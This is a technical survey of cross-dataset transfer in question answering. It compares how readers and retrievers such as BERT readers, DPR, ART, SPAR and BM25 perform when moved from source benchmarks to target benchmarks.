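To map how close datasets are, Talmor and Berant defined a force between each pair. If P₁₂ is the score of a reader trained on dataset 1 and tested on dataset 2, and P₁ and P₂ are the two target-trained references, then

F(1, 2) = P₁₂ / P₂ + P₂₁ / P₁

For SQuAD and NewsQA, F is 31.8/46.0 + 60.4/78.0 = 0.69 + 0.77 = 1.47. Each fraction is 1 minus a relative transfer loss, so F is 2 minus the sum of the two losses, and a pair that transferred perfectly both ways would score 2. SearchQA and the web version of TriviaQA score 1.63, while SQuAD and SearchQA score only 0.46. When only one direction was available, as with the small datasets, its fraction is doubled, which gives 0.39 for HotpotQA and WikiHop.

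A layout program used these values to place datasets with a high F close together. Datasets that use web snippets clustered, as did those that use Wikipedia, but WikiHop ended up far from the rest. F works well for mapping datasets, but it doesn't show how transfer differs by direction. SQuAD and HotpotQA have an F of 1.19, which combines a 30% loss for the HotpotQA reader on SQuAD with a 51% loss for the SQuAD reader on HotpotQA. F also requires a reference reader trained on each dataset, so a developer can't compute it for a new, unlabeled target.

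### Picking the source, and beating the reference

A developer should expect a larger loss than 31.5%, because that figure is for the best of several sources, and finding the best one takes labelled target examples. A developer with enough of those to compare sources could also train on them. Choosing a source at random from the table would lose 50% on average, compared with 32% for the best one. On DROP the losses are 72% and 49%, and on SearchQA 60% and 25%.

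A good source dataset can sometimes be chosen without labels from the target. For all five targets with web snippets, the best source was another dataset with web snippets. Matching the document type would have picked a good source in those cases, though no source transferred well to WikiHop.

On CQ the transferred reader beat the reference, 35.4 to 30.8, so the transfer gap is negative. CQ has only 1,300 training examples, too few to train a BERT reader well, while the transferred reader was trained on 75,000 questions over similar snippets from the web version of TriviaQA. The reference is therefore a poor estimate of how well a reader could do on CQ. Talmor and Berant also trained a reader on a mixture of the large datasets and then on CQ's examples. It reached 42.6, and the transferred reader's score is 17% lower.

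Training a reader on a related dataset first also reduces the amount of target data it needs. Talmor and Berant estimated that such a reader needs 49% of the target examples to reach 95% of full performance, compared with 86% for one trained on the target alone.

### What readers learn from a benchmark

A reader may transfer badly because it learned patterns specific to its source dataset, or well because both benchmarks reward the same superficial pattern. Sen and Saffari (2020), in *What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?*, looked for such patterns in BERT readers trained on five datasets, all of which included unanswerable questions. QuAC contains questions from conversations about Wikipedia articles, used here without the earlier turns. The scores are F1, with training datasets in rows and test datasets in columns.

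| Trained on | SQuAD 2.0 | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | QuAC | NewsQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 75.6 | 46.7 | 48.7 | 20.2 | 41.1 |
| TriviaQA | 49.8 | 58.7 | 42.1 | 20.4 | 10.5 |
| Natural Questions | 53.5 | 46.3 | 73.5 | 21.6 | 24.7 |
| QuAC | 39.4 | 33.1 | 33.8 | 33.3 | 13.8 |
| NewsQA | 52.1 | 38.4 | 41.7 | 20.4 | 60.1 |

Even the reader trained on the best source dataset loses 30% on average here, close to Talmor and Berant's figure for a different mix of datasets and a different score. The true losses may be larger, because a reader can score well above zero F1 on these datasets without using the questions. Half of SQuAD 2.0's test questions are unanswerable, and the scoring script gives full credit for returning no answer to them. A reader that never answered would score about 50, and three of the transferred readers do hardly better, at 49.8 to 53.5. On QuAC, all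 four transferred readers score between 20.2 and 21.6, and the reader trained on QuAC scores 20.2 when it gets no question.

Sen and Saffari then measured word overlap, the share of a question's words that also appear in the passage. When overlap was high, more of the five readers answered an answerable question correctly, but fewer correctly returned no answer to an unanswerable one. Readers from all five sources thus seem to have learned to rely on matching words. This reliance transfers, and it helps on targets whose questions reuse the passage's wording, but it produces wrong answers when an unanswerable question shares many words with the passage.

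In another experiment they replaced the answers of some answerable training questions with random strings of the same length from the same passage. They then tested the readers on the original answerable questions.

| Dataset | Clean labels | 10% random | 50% random | 90% random | Share of score kept at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 78.5 | 77.1 | 73.9 | 32.1 | 41% |
| Natural Questions | 70.6 | 68.1 | 60.5 | 19.4 | 27% |
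| NewsQA | 56.3 | 50.8 | 30.2 | 2.0 | 4% |
| QuAC | 20.3 | 16.4 | 1.8 | 0.3 | 1% |
| TriviaQA | 46.8 | 36.6 | 10.9 | 0.0 | 0% |

Sen and Saffari conclude that some SQuAD and Natural Questions examples can be answered trivially, without reading comprehension. A milder explanation for part of the result is that SQuAD 2.0 still has about 8,700 correctly labelled answerable questions when 90% of its labels are random, and only those labels have a consistent pattern to learn. But NewsQA and TriviaQA also kept a tenth of their correct labels, and readers trained on them scored almost nothing, so SQuAD does seem to require less comprehension.

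Their other tests support the same conclusion more directly. Shuffling the sentences of each passage lowered the SQuAD reader's score by only 5.1 points, but lowered the TriviaQA reader's by 20.0. Given only the first word of each question, the Natural Questions reader still scored 50.3. An untrained rule that returned the first person in the passage for "who", the first date for "when", and so on scored 35.9 on Natural Questions and 30.0 on SQuAD.

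Some shortcuts work on only one benchmark. Sen and Saffari negated every test question ("Who wasn't the Norse leader") and checked how often the reader still gave the original answer. The SQuAD reader almost never did, scoring 2.0, while the Natural Questions reader scored 68.9, slightly below its usual 73.5. The SQuAD reader may not have understood negation, because 85% of the questions containing "n't" in SQuAD 2.0's training set are unanswerable, and a reader can do well on them by never answering. In the other four datasets the share is between 14% and 37%, so the same rule would miss many correct answers.

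### Training on several sources

If readers learn patterns specific to one source, training on several should weaken them. Talmor and Berant tested this by training on 15,000 examples from each of five large datasets, for a total of 75,000, the same number they used for each single source. On the small targets, the mixture scored 34.0 on CQ, 18.2 on CWQ, 30.9 on ComQA, 11.7 on WikiHop and 8.6 on DROP. It beat all the single sources on ComQA alone, but it averaged only 3.7% below the best source, and using it doesn't require knowing in advance which source is best.

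Increasing the mixture from 37,000 to 375,000 examples improved scores on the small targets by 26% on average, but most of that gain came from DROP, which rose 79%, from 6.3 to 11.3. The other four improved by 8% to 17%. WikiHop rose from 12.3 to 13.3, still about 40 points below its reference, so a tenfold increase in examples did not make up for a question format that none of the sources contain.

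A larger BERT reader trained on all 375,000 examples was also more robust to distracting text. On a version of SQuAD with a distracting sentence added to each passage, it scored 66.7 EM, compared with 60.4 for a reader of the same size not trained on the mixture.

Friedman and colleagues tried to separate what is specific to each dataset from what the datasets share. Their system, MADE, uses one language model, RoBERTa, and gives each source dataset its own adapter, a small module between the model's layers with about 1% as many parameters as the model. They first train RoBERTa and all the adapters together on six datasets, then freeze RoBERTa and tune each adapter on its own dataset. For an unseen target dataset, they average the parameters of the six adapters, and of the six classifiers that score where an answer starts and ends, and run the result as a single reader.

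They tested it on six further datasets, including biomedical questions, school science textbooks and movie plots. The scores are mean zero-shot F1.

| Reader | Mean F1 on unseen datasets |
|---|---|
| MADE, averaged adapters | 63.5 |
| One reader trained on all six sources | 62.1 |
| UnifiedQA, an existing generative reader of similar size | 50.9 |
| Average of adapters trained separately on a frozen model | 42.7 |

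Most of the benefit comes from training the shared model on all the sources together. Adapters trained separately did well on their own datasets, with a mean F1 of 80.8 against 82.2 for MADE, but averaging them gave a poor reader. Friedman and colleagues suggest that the adapters had become too different to combine. MADE's advantage over the plain mixture is 1.4 points, and much of it comes from movie plots (66.9 against 63.0) and biomedical questions (66.6 against 64.1). UnifiedQA is a looser comparison because it is a different kind of model trained on other datasets. These figures rank the readers, but measuring the transfer gap would also require readers trained on the target datasets.

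### Effective robustness

Other researchers have looked for a better reader in the model itself. Comparing drops across models is misleading, because a weak reader has less to lose. Awadalla and colleagues avoided this with effective robustness, a measure from earlier work on image classifiers. They plotted over 350 models with the F1 on SQuAD on one axis and the mean F1 on 15 other datasets on the other. They then fitted a trend to the models that had gone through full fine-tuning on SQuAD. If x is a model's SQuAD score, y its mean score elsewhere and β(x) the trend's prediction for y, then

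effective robustness = y − β(x)

The trend is close to a straight line once both scores are on a logit scale, log(p / (1 − p)), which stretches differences near 0 and 1. Suppose the trend predicts that a model scoring 85 on SQuAD will score 55 on another benchmark, and that a model scoring 70 will score 50. A reader that scores 85 and 58 has an effective robustness of 3 points. A reader that scores 70 and 50 has none, even though its score drops by only 20 points, compared with 27 for the first reader.

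By this measure, size and architecture made little difference. Awadalla and colleagues compared sizes among BERT and GPT-2 models, and architectures among models that all had a span classifier but differed in pretraining data. Larger models can still do better on new datasets, but only by about as much as their SQuAD scores predict. Methods that train only a few parameters, such as LoRA and adapters, did no better or worse than full fine-tuning. Models trained with RXF and FreeLB, two methods designed to improve robustness, also scored about as well as their SQuAD scores predicted, as did six copies of one model fine-tuned from different random starts.

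How the reader produces an answer did matter when training data was scarce. With 16 to 1,024 SQuAD examples, readers with a new span classifier stayed near the trend, while readers fine-tuned to generate the answer mostly lay above it. A span classifier starts with random weights and learns everything about answering from the source. A generative reader uses the language model's existing output weights, and Awadalla and colleagues suggest that this preserves some of the model's ability to answer without training.

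The same reasoning would explain why prompted models lie highest above the trend. They are not fine-tuned on the source dataset, so they cannot overfit to it, and an example or two in the prompt changes no weights. But part of their advantage comes from how the measure works. A fine-tuned reader's SQuAD score includes whatever it gained from SQuAD's training set, such as its span conventions. A zero-shot prompted model treats SQuAD like any other dataset, so its score should drop less on the others for that reason alone. Raw scores on the other 15 datasets are a fairer comparison, and on those the best prompted and best fine-tuned models were about level in 2022.

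Not every dataset matched the averages. On SearchQA, most prompted models had no advantage, apart from the two largest kinds tested, GPT-J and the 175-billion-parameter OPT. On DROP, readers gained little until they passed about 70 F1 on SQuAD and then improved quickly. Awadalla and colleagues used only SQuAD as a source, so their results don't show whether the trend holds for readers trained on other material, such as trivia or news.

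### Fine-tuned language models since 2025

A general-purpose language model can answer questions from a passage before anyone trains it as a reader. Researchers can therefore also test whether source training makes the model better on the target than it was without that training. BERT could not provide this baseline because it needed a trained span classifier to answer questions.

The broadest recent test is by Misrahi, Chirkova and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Large Language Models for Multi-Domain Retrieval-Augmented-Generation*. They fine-tuned three models with LoRA on about 450,000 questions from ten datasets, including SQuAD, HotpotQA, TriviaQA and Natural Questions. Each training example included five retrieved documents. They tested the readers before and after training on several kinds of question, using the same retriever and reranker both times. The scores are the share of answers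 that another language model judged correct.

| Reader | General | Biomedical | Web search | Context-critical | Long-form | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, untrained | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, fine-tuned | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3 8B, untrained | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
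| Mistral 7B, untrained | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Mistral 7B, fine-tuned | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.59 |

Fine-tuning helped on general questions and on SearchQA, the web-search set, both of which resemble the training data. On biomedical questions, only the smallest model gained noticeably. None of the three models improved on context-critical questions, which concern particular movie plots, course syllabuses or technical problems and can't be answered from memory. All three got worse on long-form questions about finance, hobbies and science, which require an explanation. Llama 3 8B fell from 0.61 to 0.49 on these, which left its overall average lower after fine-tuning on ten source datasets than before.

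Misrahi and colleagues give answer style as one cause. Most reference answers in the training data are a few words long, so training pushes the model away from the fuller answers it would otherwise write. To test this, they had Mistral 7B write answers from the same retrieved documents and trained the readers on those instead. These readers did slightly worse on general questions but better on every other kind, and had the best results overall.

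The style explanation is incomplete, because answer style can also interfere with how well a reader uses its documents. When Misrahi and colleagues gave the 8-billion-parameter model the correct documents for a set of biomedical questions, it scored 0.78 without fine-tuning, 0.75 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.81 after training on the longer answers. Training only the matrices that determine which words the model attends to gave 0.79, which was also no worse than the score without fine-tuning.

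Source training still helps small models on a narrow task. *Knowledge Extraction on Semi-Structured Content* (2025) fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to answer questions about web pages. Its accuracy rose from 72.6% to 81.0% on websites outside its training data, compared with 98% on websites it had trained on. Large models had much less to gain, since GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model reached up to 97% on the unfamiliar sites without fine-tuning.

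Transfer also depends on the distance between source and target in two related tasks. *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to extract shared and conflicting statements from pairs of texts, leaving out one domain at a time. The loss was small between two kinds of news but 4.79 to 6.67 F1 points on peer reviews. *TAPR* (2026) trained a model to rewrite prompts for another model. Training on the target dataset was mostly best, but a rewriter trained on Natural Questions often helped on other datasets too. Training the rewriter on several datasets together worked less well than training it on one, unlike with MADE's mixture.

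Comparing a general-purpose model with a fine-tuned reader also requires a score other than exact match or F1. In *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale*, Ho, Huang and colleagues (2025) prompted eight open models on four datasets and had people mark 1,288 of the answers. Exact match correlated with the human marks at only 0.22 and F1 at 0.40, while the best language-model judge reached 0.85. Exact match gives no credit to the answer "Two field goals between 25 and 40 yards were made" when the reference is "2".

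The choice of score can change which model ranks higher. On HotpotQA, Gemma 2 9B scored 56.4 on exact match and the larger Qwen 2 72B scored 38.4, but the judge marked 88.7% of Gemma's answers correct and 91.5% of Qwen's. Fine-tuning on a benchmark teaches its answer format, so exact match can rise sharply after source training even when the reader finds no more answers than before. The judge was also weak on questions about people's occupations, where its correlation with the human marks was only 0.35, mainly because it was too lenient when an answer listed more or fewer jobs than the reference.

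A general-purpose model used without fine-tuning has no source benchmark, but it can still face distribution shift from its pretraining text. *Natural Context Drift Undermines the Natural Language Understanding of Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on Wikipedia passages that editors had since changed. Accuracy fell on benchmarks including SQuAD 2.0 and HotpotQA as the edited passages became less similar in meaning to the earlier versions. The loss was larger on benchmarks that depend on matching wording than on those that need deeper reasoning. On the same passages, people's accuracy did not fall consistently, so the edits had not simply made the questions unanswerable.

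## Transfer of retrievers

Retrievers, unlike readers, have a strong untrained alternative, BM25, which can't suffer from training on the wrong benchmark. A transferred retriever is therefore compared on the target benchmark with both BM25 and a retriever trained on that benchmark. In 2021, most trained retrievers scored below BM25 outside their source benchmark. The best retrievers of 2026 score above it on nearly every public dataset, but the exceptions are hard to predict.

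### How BM25 and dense retrievers score a document

BM25 adds up a score for every question word t that occurs in a document d:

score(q, d) = Σ_t IDF(t) × f(t, d) × (k₁ + 1) / (f(t, d) + k₁ × (1 − b + b × |d| / L))

Here f(t, d) is how often the word occurs in the document, |d| is the document's length, L is the average document length in the corpus, and k₁ and b are constants that developers usually leave at default values. IDF(t), the inverse document frequency, is higher for rarer words. A common version is ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5)), where N is the number of documents and n is the number that contain the word.

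If "Furset" occurs in 20 of 21 million passages and "born" in 1.5 million, their IDFs are 13.8 and 2.6. For the question "Where was Arve Furset born?", a match on the surname then counts about five times as much as a match on "born". Each repetition of a word adds less to the score. With k₁ = 0.9 and b = 0.4, the values that Thakur and colleagues used, a word that occurs twice in a passage of average length counts 1.31 times as much as a word that occurs once, and this factor stays below 1.9 however often the word occurs.

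BM25 computes N, n and L from whatever corpus it searches, so it adjusts to a new vocabulary without any labels. But it finds only documents that share words with the question, which is why it failed almost completely on QUIT.

A dense retriever such as DPR has two encoders, usually two copies of BERT that training then changes separately. The question encoder f_q and the document encoder f_d each produce a vector of the same length, and the score is their dot product, the sum of the products of matching entries:

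s(q, d) = f_q(q) · f_d(d)

Because f_d doesn't depend on the question, a developer can compute all the document vectors once and store them. Training uses a contrastive loss, which compares one relevant document d⁺ with several irrelevant ones d⁻, called negatives:

L = −log [ exp(s(q, d⁺)/τ) / (exp(s(q, d⁺)/τ) + Σ_i exp(s(q, d_i⁻)/τ)) ]

The fraction is the probability a softmax over the scores gives the relevant document, and the constant τ sets how sharply the softmax separates the scores. If τ is 1, the relevant document scores 2 and two negatives score 1 and 0, the probability is 0.67 and the loss is 0.41. Adding a third negative that also scores 2 cuts the probability to 0.40 and raises the loss to 0.92. Developers look for such hard negatives because easy ones soon add little to the loss. As negatives, DPR uses the passages for other questions in the same training batch plus, for each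 question, one irrelevant passage that BM25 ranks highly. ANCE, a later dense retriever, takes its hard negatives from its own index during training.

In this procedure, the encoders learn about relevance only from the source questions and the passages contrasted with them. If the target questions differ from the source questions, f_q can map a new kind of question to the wrong part of the vector space. If the documents differ, f_d can give nearly the same vector to passages that it never had to separate in source training, and the stored vectors cannot be corrected at question time. If the target defines relevance differently, as ArguAna does by treating counter-arguments as the relevant documents, both encoders can work as trained and the retriever can still rank the wrong document first.

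### BEIR in 2021

Developers of trained retrievers used to report large gains over BM25 on the benchmark that supplied the training data. BEIR tests transfer to 18 target datasets covering nine tasks, including question answering, fact checking, citation prediction and finding duplicate questions. The corpora range from 3,600 documents to 15 million, and average query length ranges from 3 words to 193. Thakur and colleagues ran nine retrievers and one reranker on these datasets. The trained systems all used MS MARCO as training data except DPR, which used Natural Questions, TriviaQA and two smaller question answering datasets.

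The table gives nDCG@10 for seven of the retrievers. SPARTA learns weights for individual words. docT5query uses a language model to write likely questions for each document, appends them to the document, and searches with BM25. TAS-B is a dense retriever that also learns to imitate the scores of slower, more accurate models. ColBERT stores a vector for every token instead of one per passage, and scores a passage by adding up the best match for each question token.

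| Dataset | BM25 | SPARTA | docT5query | DPR | ANCE | TAS-B | ColBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MS MARCO (source for all but BM25 and DPR) | 0.228 | 0.351 | 0.338 | 0.177 | 0.388 | 0.408 | 0.401 |
| Natural Questions (a source for DPR) | 0.329 | 0.398 | 0.399 | 0.474 | 0.446 | 0.463 | 0.524 |
| HotpotQA | 0.603 | 0.492 | 0.580 | 0.391 | 0.456 | 0.584 | 0.593 |
| BioASQ (biomedical questions) | 0.465 | 0.351 | 0.431 | 0.127 | 0.306 | 0.383 | 0.474 |
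| TREC-COVID (research papers) | 0.656 | 0.538 | 0.713 | 0.332 | 0.654 | 0.481 | 0.677 |
| Touché-2020 (arguments) | 0.367 | 0.175 | 0.347 | 0.131 | 0.240 | 0.162 | 0.202 |
| Quora (duplicate questions) | 0.789 | 0.630 | 0.802 | 0.248 | 0.852 | 0.835 | 0.854 |
| Average against BM25, 18 datasets | – | −20.3% | +1.6% | −47.7% | −7.4% | −2.8% | +2.5% |

On MS MARCO, every retriever trained there beat BM25, by 7 to 18 points. Over the other datasets, only docT5query and ColBERT still beat it, and only slightly. Thakur and colleagues conclude that source performance is not a good indicator of target performance. The clearest case is SPARTA and docT5query. Their scores differ by 0.013 on MS MARCO, but over the other datasets their results relative to BM25 differ by 22 percentage points. SPARTA learned which words mattered on MS MARCO, while docT5query keeps BM25's scoring and adds words for it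 to match. ANCE, TAS-B and ColBERT score too close together on MS MARCO for their order there to predict much.

BEIR includes few retrievers trained on the target dataset, so most of these numbers show only whether a retriever beats BM25, not how large its transfer gap is. The first two rows allow a rough estimate. On Natural Questions, TAS-B scored only 0.011 below DPR, which had trained on that dataset. On MS MARCO, where TAS-B had trained, DPR scored 0.177 against 0.408 for TAS-B, a relative loss of 57%. Some of that difference is due to DPR's simpler training, but it is consistent with MS MARCO being the better source, since it has more and broader questions.

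Some of the dense retrievers' failures have little to do with subject matter. TAS-B scored below ANCE on both TREC-COVID and Touché-2020, and the documents it retrieved were much shorter. On TREC-COVID, the documents in its top ten had a median length of 10 words, compared with 160 for ANCE. On Touché-2020, the medians were 14 and 89. Thakur and colleagues attribute the difference in length to the loss function.

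Part of BM25's strength also comes from how people labelled the data. Annotators can't judge every document in a large corpus, so they judge a pool returned by existing search systems, and the scoring counts everything else as irrelevant. If those systems match words, a dense retriever gets no credit for a relevant document that uses different ones. On TREC-COVID, annotators had not judged 6.4% of BM25's top ten results, 14.4% of ANCE's and 31.8% of TAS-B's. Thakur and colleagues judged the 980 missing pairs themselves, without knowing which system had found each one. BM25's score rose from 0.656 to 0.668, ANCE's from 0.654 to 0.735 and TAS-B's from 0.481 to 0.555. ANCE, which had nearly tied with BM25, was now ahead, while TAS-B still trailed. TREC-COVID had drawn its pool from many different systems, so datasets whose pools came mostly from word matching may be more biased.

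### Simple questions about obscure entities

BEIR's datasets differ from MS MARCO in many ways. Sciavolino, Zhong and colleagues (2021), in *Simple Entity-Centric Questions Challenge Dense Retrievers*, found a large failure with a much smaller shift. They took 24 relations from Wikidata, such as place of birth, wrote one question template for each, and filled each template with up to 1,000 facts. The corpus is the Wikipedia collection that DPR normally searches, and a relevant passage is still one that contains the answer, so only the questions change.

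The scores are top-20 accuracy, the percentage of questions for which at least one of the first 20 passages contains the answer. The macro-average is the mean of the 24 relation scores. The micro-average counts every question equally.

| Questions ([E] is the entity) | DPR, trained on Natural Questions | DPR, trained on four datasets | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of [E]? | 77.3 | 78.9 | 90.6 |
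| Where was [E] born? | 25.4 | 41.8 | 75.3 |
| Who is [E]'s child? | 19.2 | 33.8 | 85.0 |
| Who is the author of [E]? | 75.7 | 77.8 | 73.0 |
| EntityQuestions, macro-average | 49.7 | 56.7 | 72.0 |
| EntityQuestions, micro-average | 49.5 | 56.6 | 71.3 |
| Natural Questions, for comparison | 80.1 | 79.4 | 64.4 |

For a question about Arve Furset's birthplace, DPR's first three passages were about Gard Agdi, Yrsa and Arvid Noe, who have vaguely similar Nordic names. The first sentence of the article on Furset gives the birthplace.

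Sciavolino and colleagues separately tested the two things that are new to DPR here, the entity and the form of the question. For the entity test, they took three relations and sorted the entities in them into eight groups by how many Wikipedia links point to each one. DPR did well on the most common entities and quickly got worse on rarer ones, while BM25 changed much less. DPR also did better on entities that appeared in its training questions than on randomly chosen ones.

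To test the effect of question form, they fine-tuned DPR on up to 8,000 questions from a single template. No word from the training facts appeared in the test facts, so the test questions used the same template with new entities.

| Top-20 accuracy | Place of birth | Headquarters | Creator |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPR, trained on Natural Questions | 25.4 | 70.0 | 54.1 |
| Fine-tuned on the template | 73.9 | 84.0 | 80.0 |
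| Fine-tuned on a paraphrase of the template | 74.7 | 79.9 | 76.2 |
| Fine-tuned, passage encoder only | 72.8 | 84.2 | 78.0 |
| Fine-tuned, question encoder only | 45.4 | 72.8 | 73.4 |
| BM25 | 75.3 | 85.0 | 72.6 |

DPR can handle a common entity in an unfamiliar kind of question, or an unfamiliar entity in a familiar kind, but it fails when both the entity and the kind of question are unfamiliar. The paraphrase worked nearly as well as the exact template, so DPR had not simply memorized the wording.

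The last rows show that the fault lies mostly in the passage encoder. Before fine-tuning, the vectors of passages that answer birthplace questions lay close together, so no question vector could separate them well. Fine-tuning spread them out. However, changing the passage encoder requires recomputing the whole index, and a developer would have to do this for every new kind of question.

Fine-tuning to repair the retriever doesn't transfer well either. Training on birthplace questions raised average accuracy over all 24 relations only from 49.7 to 56.2, and cut accuracy on Natural Questions from 80.1 to 62.8. When Sciavolino and colleagues mixed Natural Questions back into the training, accuracy on that benchmark rose to 70.8, but the average over the relations fell to 47.4, below the original 49.7.

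DPR did better when it was first trained on a sample of PAQ, a large set of machine-generated questions about Wikipedia that is more varied than Natural Questions. The passage encoder was then frozen, and a separate question encoder was fine-tuned for each relation. The macro-average reached 68.4, compared with 61.6 for the same procedure starting from Natural Questions and 72.0 for BM25.

### Training without labelled passages

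DPR is trained on labels that mark which passage answers each source question. Sachan, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *Questions Are All You Need to Train a Dense Passage Retriever*, replaced those labels with relevance scores from a general language model. Their method, ART, needs only questions and a corpus as training data.

1. The retriever finds the 32 passages z that score highest for a question q, and a softmax turns their scores into a probability distribution.
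2. A language model with 3 billion parameters, which training leaves unchanged, takes each passage with an instruction to write a question based on it. The program records how probable the model finds the actual question, as the mean log-probability of its tokens, (1/|q|) Σ_t log p(q_t | q_<t, z).
3. A second softmax turns these 32 values into a target distribution.
4. Training adjusts both encoders to reduce the KL divergence, a measure of how far the retriever's distribution is from the target one.

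The question "Where is the bowling hall of fame located?" is likely given a passage that places the hall in Arlington and unlikely given a passage about a song called "Hall of Fame". Every 500 steps, the program recomputes the vectors of all 21 million passages.

Sachan and colleagues trained retrievers on each target dataset as well as on Natural Questions, so their results show the gap between transferred retrievers and those trained on the target. They report top-20 accuracy, and all the datasets use the same Wikipedia corpus.

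| Target | BM25 | DPR from Natural Questions | DPR trained on target | Relative loss | ART from Natural Questions | ART trained on target | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 71.1 | 48.9 | 63.2 | 23% | 68.0 | 75.3 | 10% |
| TriviaQA | 76.4 | 69.0 | 79.4 | 13% | 79.8 | 82.9 | 4% |
| WebQuestions | 62.4 | 68.8 | 73.2 | 6% | 73.4 | 75.7 | 3% |

On every target, ART loses at most about half as much as DPR. The retrievers' losses are smaller than the roughly 30% that readers lost, but top-20 accuracy doesn't change when a passage drops from first place to twentieth. BM25's lead isn't always a transfer problem, since on SQuAD even a DPR trained on that dataset scored below BM25. SQuAD's question writers could see the passage and reused its words, which favors BM25's word matching.

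On EntityQuestions, ART trained on Natural Questions reached a macro-average of 64.3, above DPR's 49.7 but below BM25's 71.2 in the same evaluation. ART trained on MS MARCO's questions reached 75.3, above BM25, but further training on a larger set of Natural Questions lowered its score to 69.2. Sachan and colleagues suspect that MS MARCO's questions resemble the EntityQuestions templates, which would fit the fine-tuning results above.

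ART did less well on BEIR, where it averaged 0.404 against 0.416 for BM25. Without MS MARCO, whose questions ART had trained on, the averages are 0.410 and 0.430. On Touché-2020, ART scored 0.162 and BM25 0.368. A language model's general estimate of how well a passage fits a question helps with new questions over Wikipedia, but less with tasks that define relevance differently.

### Teaching a dense retriever to match words

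The EntityQuestions failures could mean that a single vector is bad at recording exact names. Chen, Lakhotia and colleagues (2021), in *Salient Phrase Aware Dense Retrieval*, tested this by training a dense retriever to imitate BM25, without human labels. They ran BM25 on 37 million random Wikipedia sentences, using the top 10 passages for each as positives and 5 lower-ranked passages as hard negatives, and trained with DPR's contrastive loss.

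The imitation worked. When Chen and colleagues shuffled the words of each question, DPR's top-20 accuracy on Natural Questions fell from 77.4 to 69.4, while the imitator's went from 60.9 to 60.8, as a word-matching method's should. Their full system, SPAR, joins the imitator's vectors to those of an ordinary dense retriever such as DPR, with a weight μ on the imitator's question vector. The dot product of the joined vectors is then

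s_SPAR(q, d) = s_DPR(q, d) + μ × s_imitator(q, d)

so one search over one index gives the sum of both scores. Chen and colleagues also tried starting DPR's training from the imitator's weights, and the result was no better than ordinary DPR at top-20 accuracy (78.1 against 78.3, compared with 82.2 for the joined vectors). Training on the source benchmark seems to have erased most of the word matching that the encoders began with. This suggests that DPR's weakness with names comes from what its training rewards more than from any limit on what a vector can hold.

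Chen and colleagues report micro-averages on EntityQuestions and Sachan and colleagues report macro-averages, so comparing their results takes some care. The two averages differ by less than a point in Sciavolino and colleagues' data, so the training sources matter more than the averaging.

| Retriever | Training data | Top-20 accuracy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPR | Natural Questions | 49.7 | macro |
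| DPR | four question answering datasets | 56.6 | micro |
| ART | Natural Questions, questions only | 64.3 | macro |
| BM25 | none | 70.8 / 71.2 | micro / macro |
| BM25 and DPR combined | four datasets, for DPR | 73.3 | micro |
| SPAR | four datasets, plus Wikipedia sentences | 73.6 | micro |
| ART | MS MARCO, questions only | 75.3 | macro |

The imitator also transfers well. An imitator trained on MS MARCO sentences and combined with DPR averaged 80.5 over five question answering datasets, compared with 80.9 for the one trained on Wikipedia. On BEIR, versions of SPAR had the best score on 11 of 14 datasets among the retrievers that Chen and colleagues compared.

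### Where single-search retrievers stand in 2026

*A Systematic Multi-Domain Evaluation of Document Retrievers* (Velev and Spitz, 2026) is the broadest recent test. It runs 33 retrievers on seven benchmarks, including BEIR, with its 14 public datasets. Each retriever has one fixed setup and searches once per question, unlike agents that search in several steps. Of the 32 retrievers other than BM25, 24 score above it on average on BEIR, one ties with it, and seven, mostly older models such as DPR, ANCE and SPARTA, score below it.

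The table gives nDCG@10 for BM25, TAS-B as a representative of retrievers from 2021, and three of the stronger retrievers. SPLADE-v3 gives each text weights over BERT's whole vocabulary, including related words the text does not contain. GTE is a mid-sized encoder trained on a broad mixture of data, and NV-Embed-v2 is built on Mistral 7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model.

| Dataset | BM25 | TAS-B | SPLADE-v3 | GTE (large v1.5) | NV-Embed-v2 |
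|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC-COVID | 0.595 | 0.481 | 0.733 | 0.772 | 0.839 |
| NFCorpus (nutrition) | 0.322 | 0.319 | 0.363 | 0.370 | 0.445 |
| Natural Questions | 0.305 | 0.463 | 0.586 | 0.559 | 0.640 |
| HotpotQA | 0.633 | 0.584 | 0.693 | 0.682 | 0.833 |
| FiQA (finance) | 0.236 | 0.297 | 0.381 | 0.608 | 0.649 |
| ArguAna | 0.397 | 0.427 | 0.506 | 0.720 | 0.696 |
| Touché-2020 | 0.442 | 0.162 | 0.310 | 0.216 | 0.362 |
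| CQADupStack (forum questions) | 0.302 | 0.314 | 0.345 | 0.423 | 0.489 |
| Quora | 0.789 | 0.834 | 0.814 | 0.897 | 0.886 |
| DBPedia (entities) | 0.318 | 0.385 | 0.451 | 0.463 | 0.494 |
| SCIDOCS (citations) | 0.149 | 0.148 | 0.157 | 0.263 | 0.226 |
| FEVER (fact checking) | 0.651 | 0.700 | 0.806 | 0.939 | 0.894 |
| Climate-FEVER | 0.165 | 0.228 | 0.250 | 0.485 | 0.317 |
| SciFact (scientific claims) | 0.679 | 0.643 | 0.716 | 0.827 | 0.803 |
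| Average | 0.427 | 0.427 | 0.508 | 0.587 | 0.612 |

TAS-B beats BM25 on 8 of the 14 datasets, and the three newer retrievers beat BM25 on all but Touché-2020, where it scores higher than all 32 other methods. The two closest methods also search with BM25, after a language model has added words to the query or the documents. The best retriever that doesn't use BM25, EmbeddingGemma, scores 0.369. Over five years, larger models and more training data have narrowed BM25's lead on this dataset.

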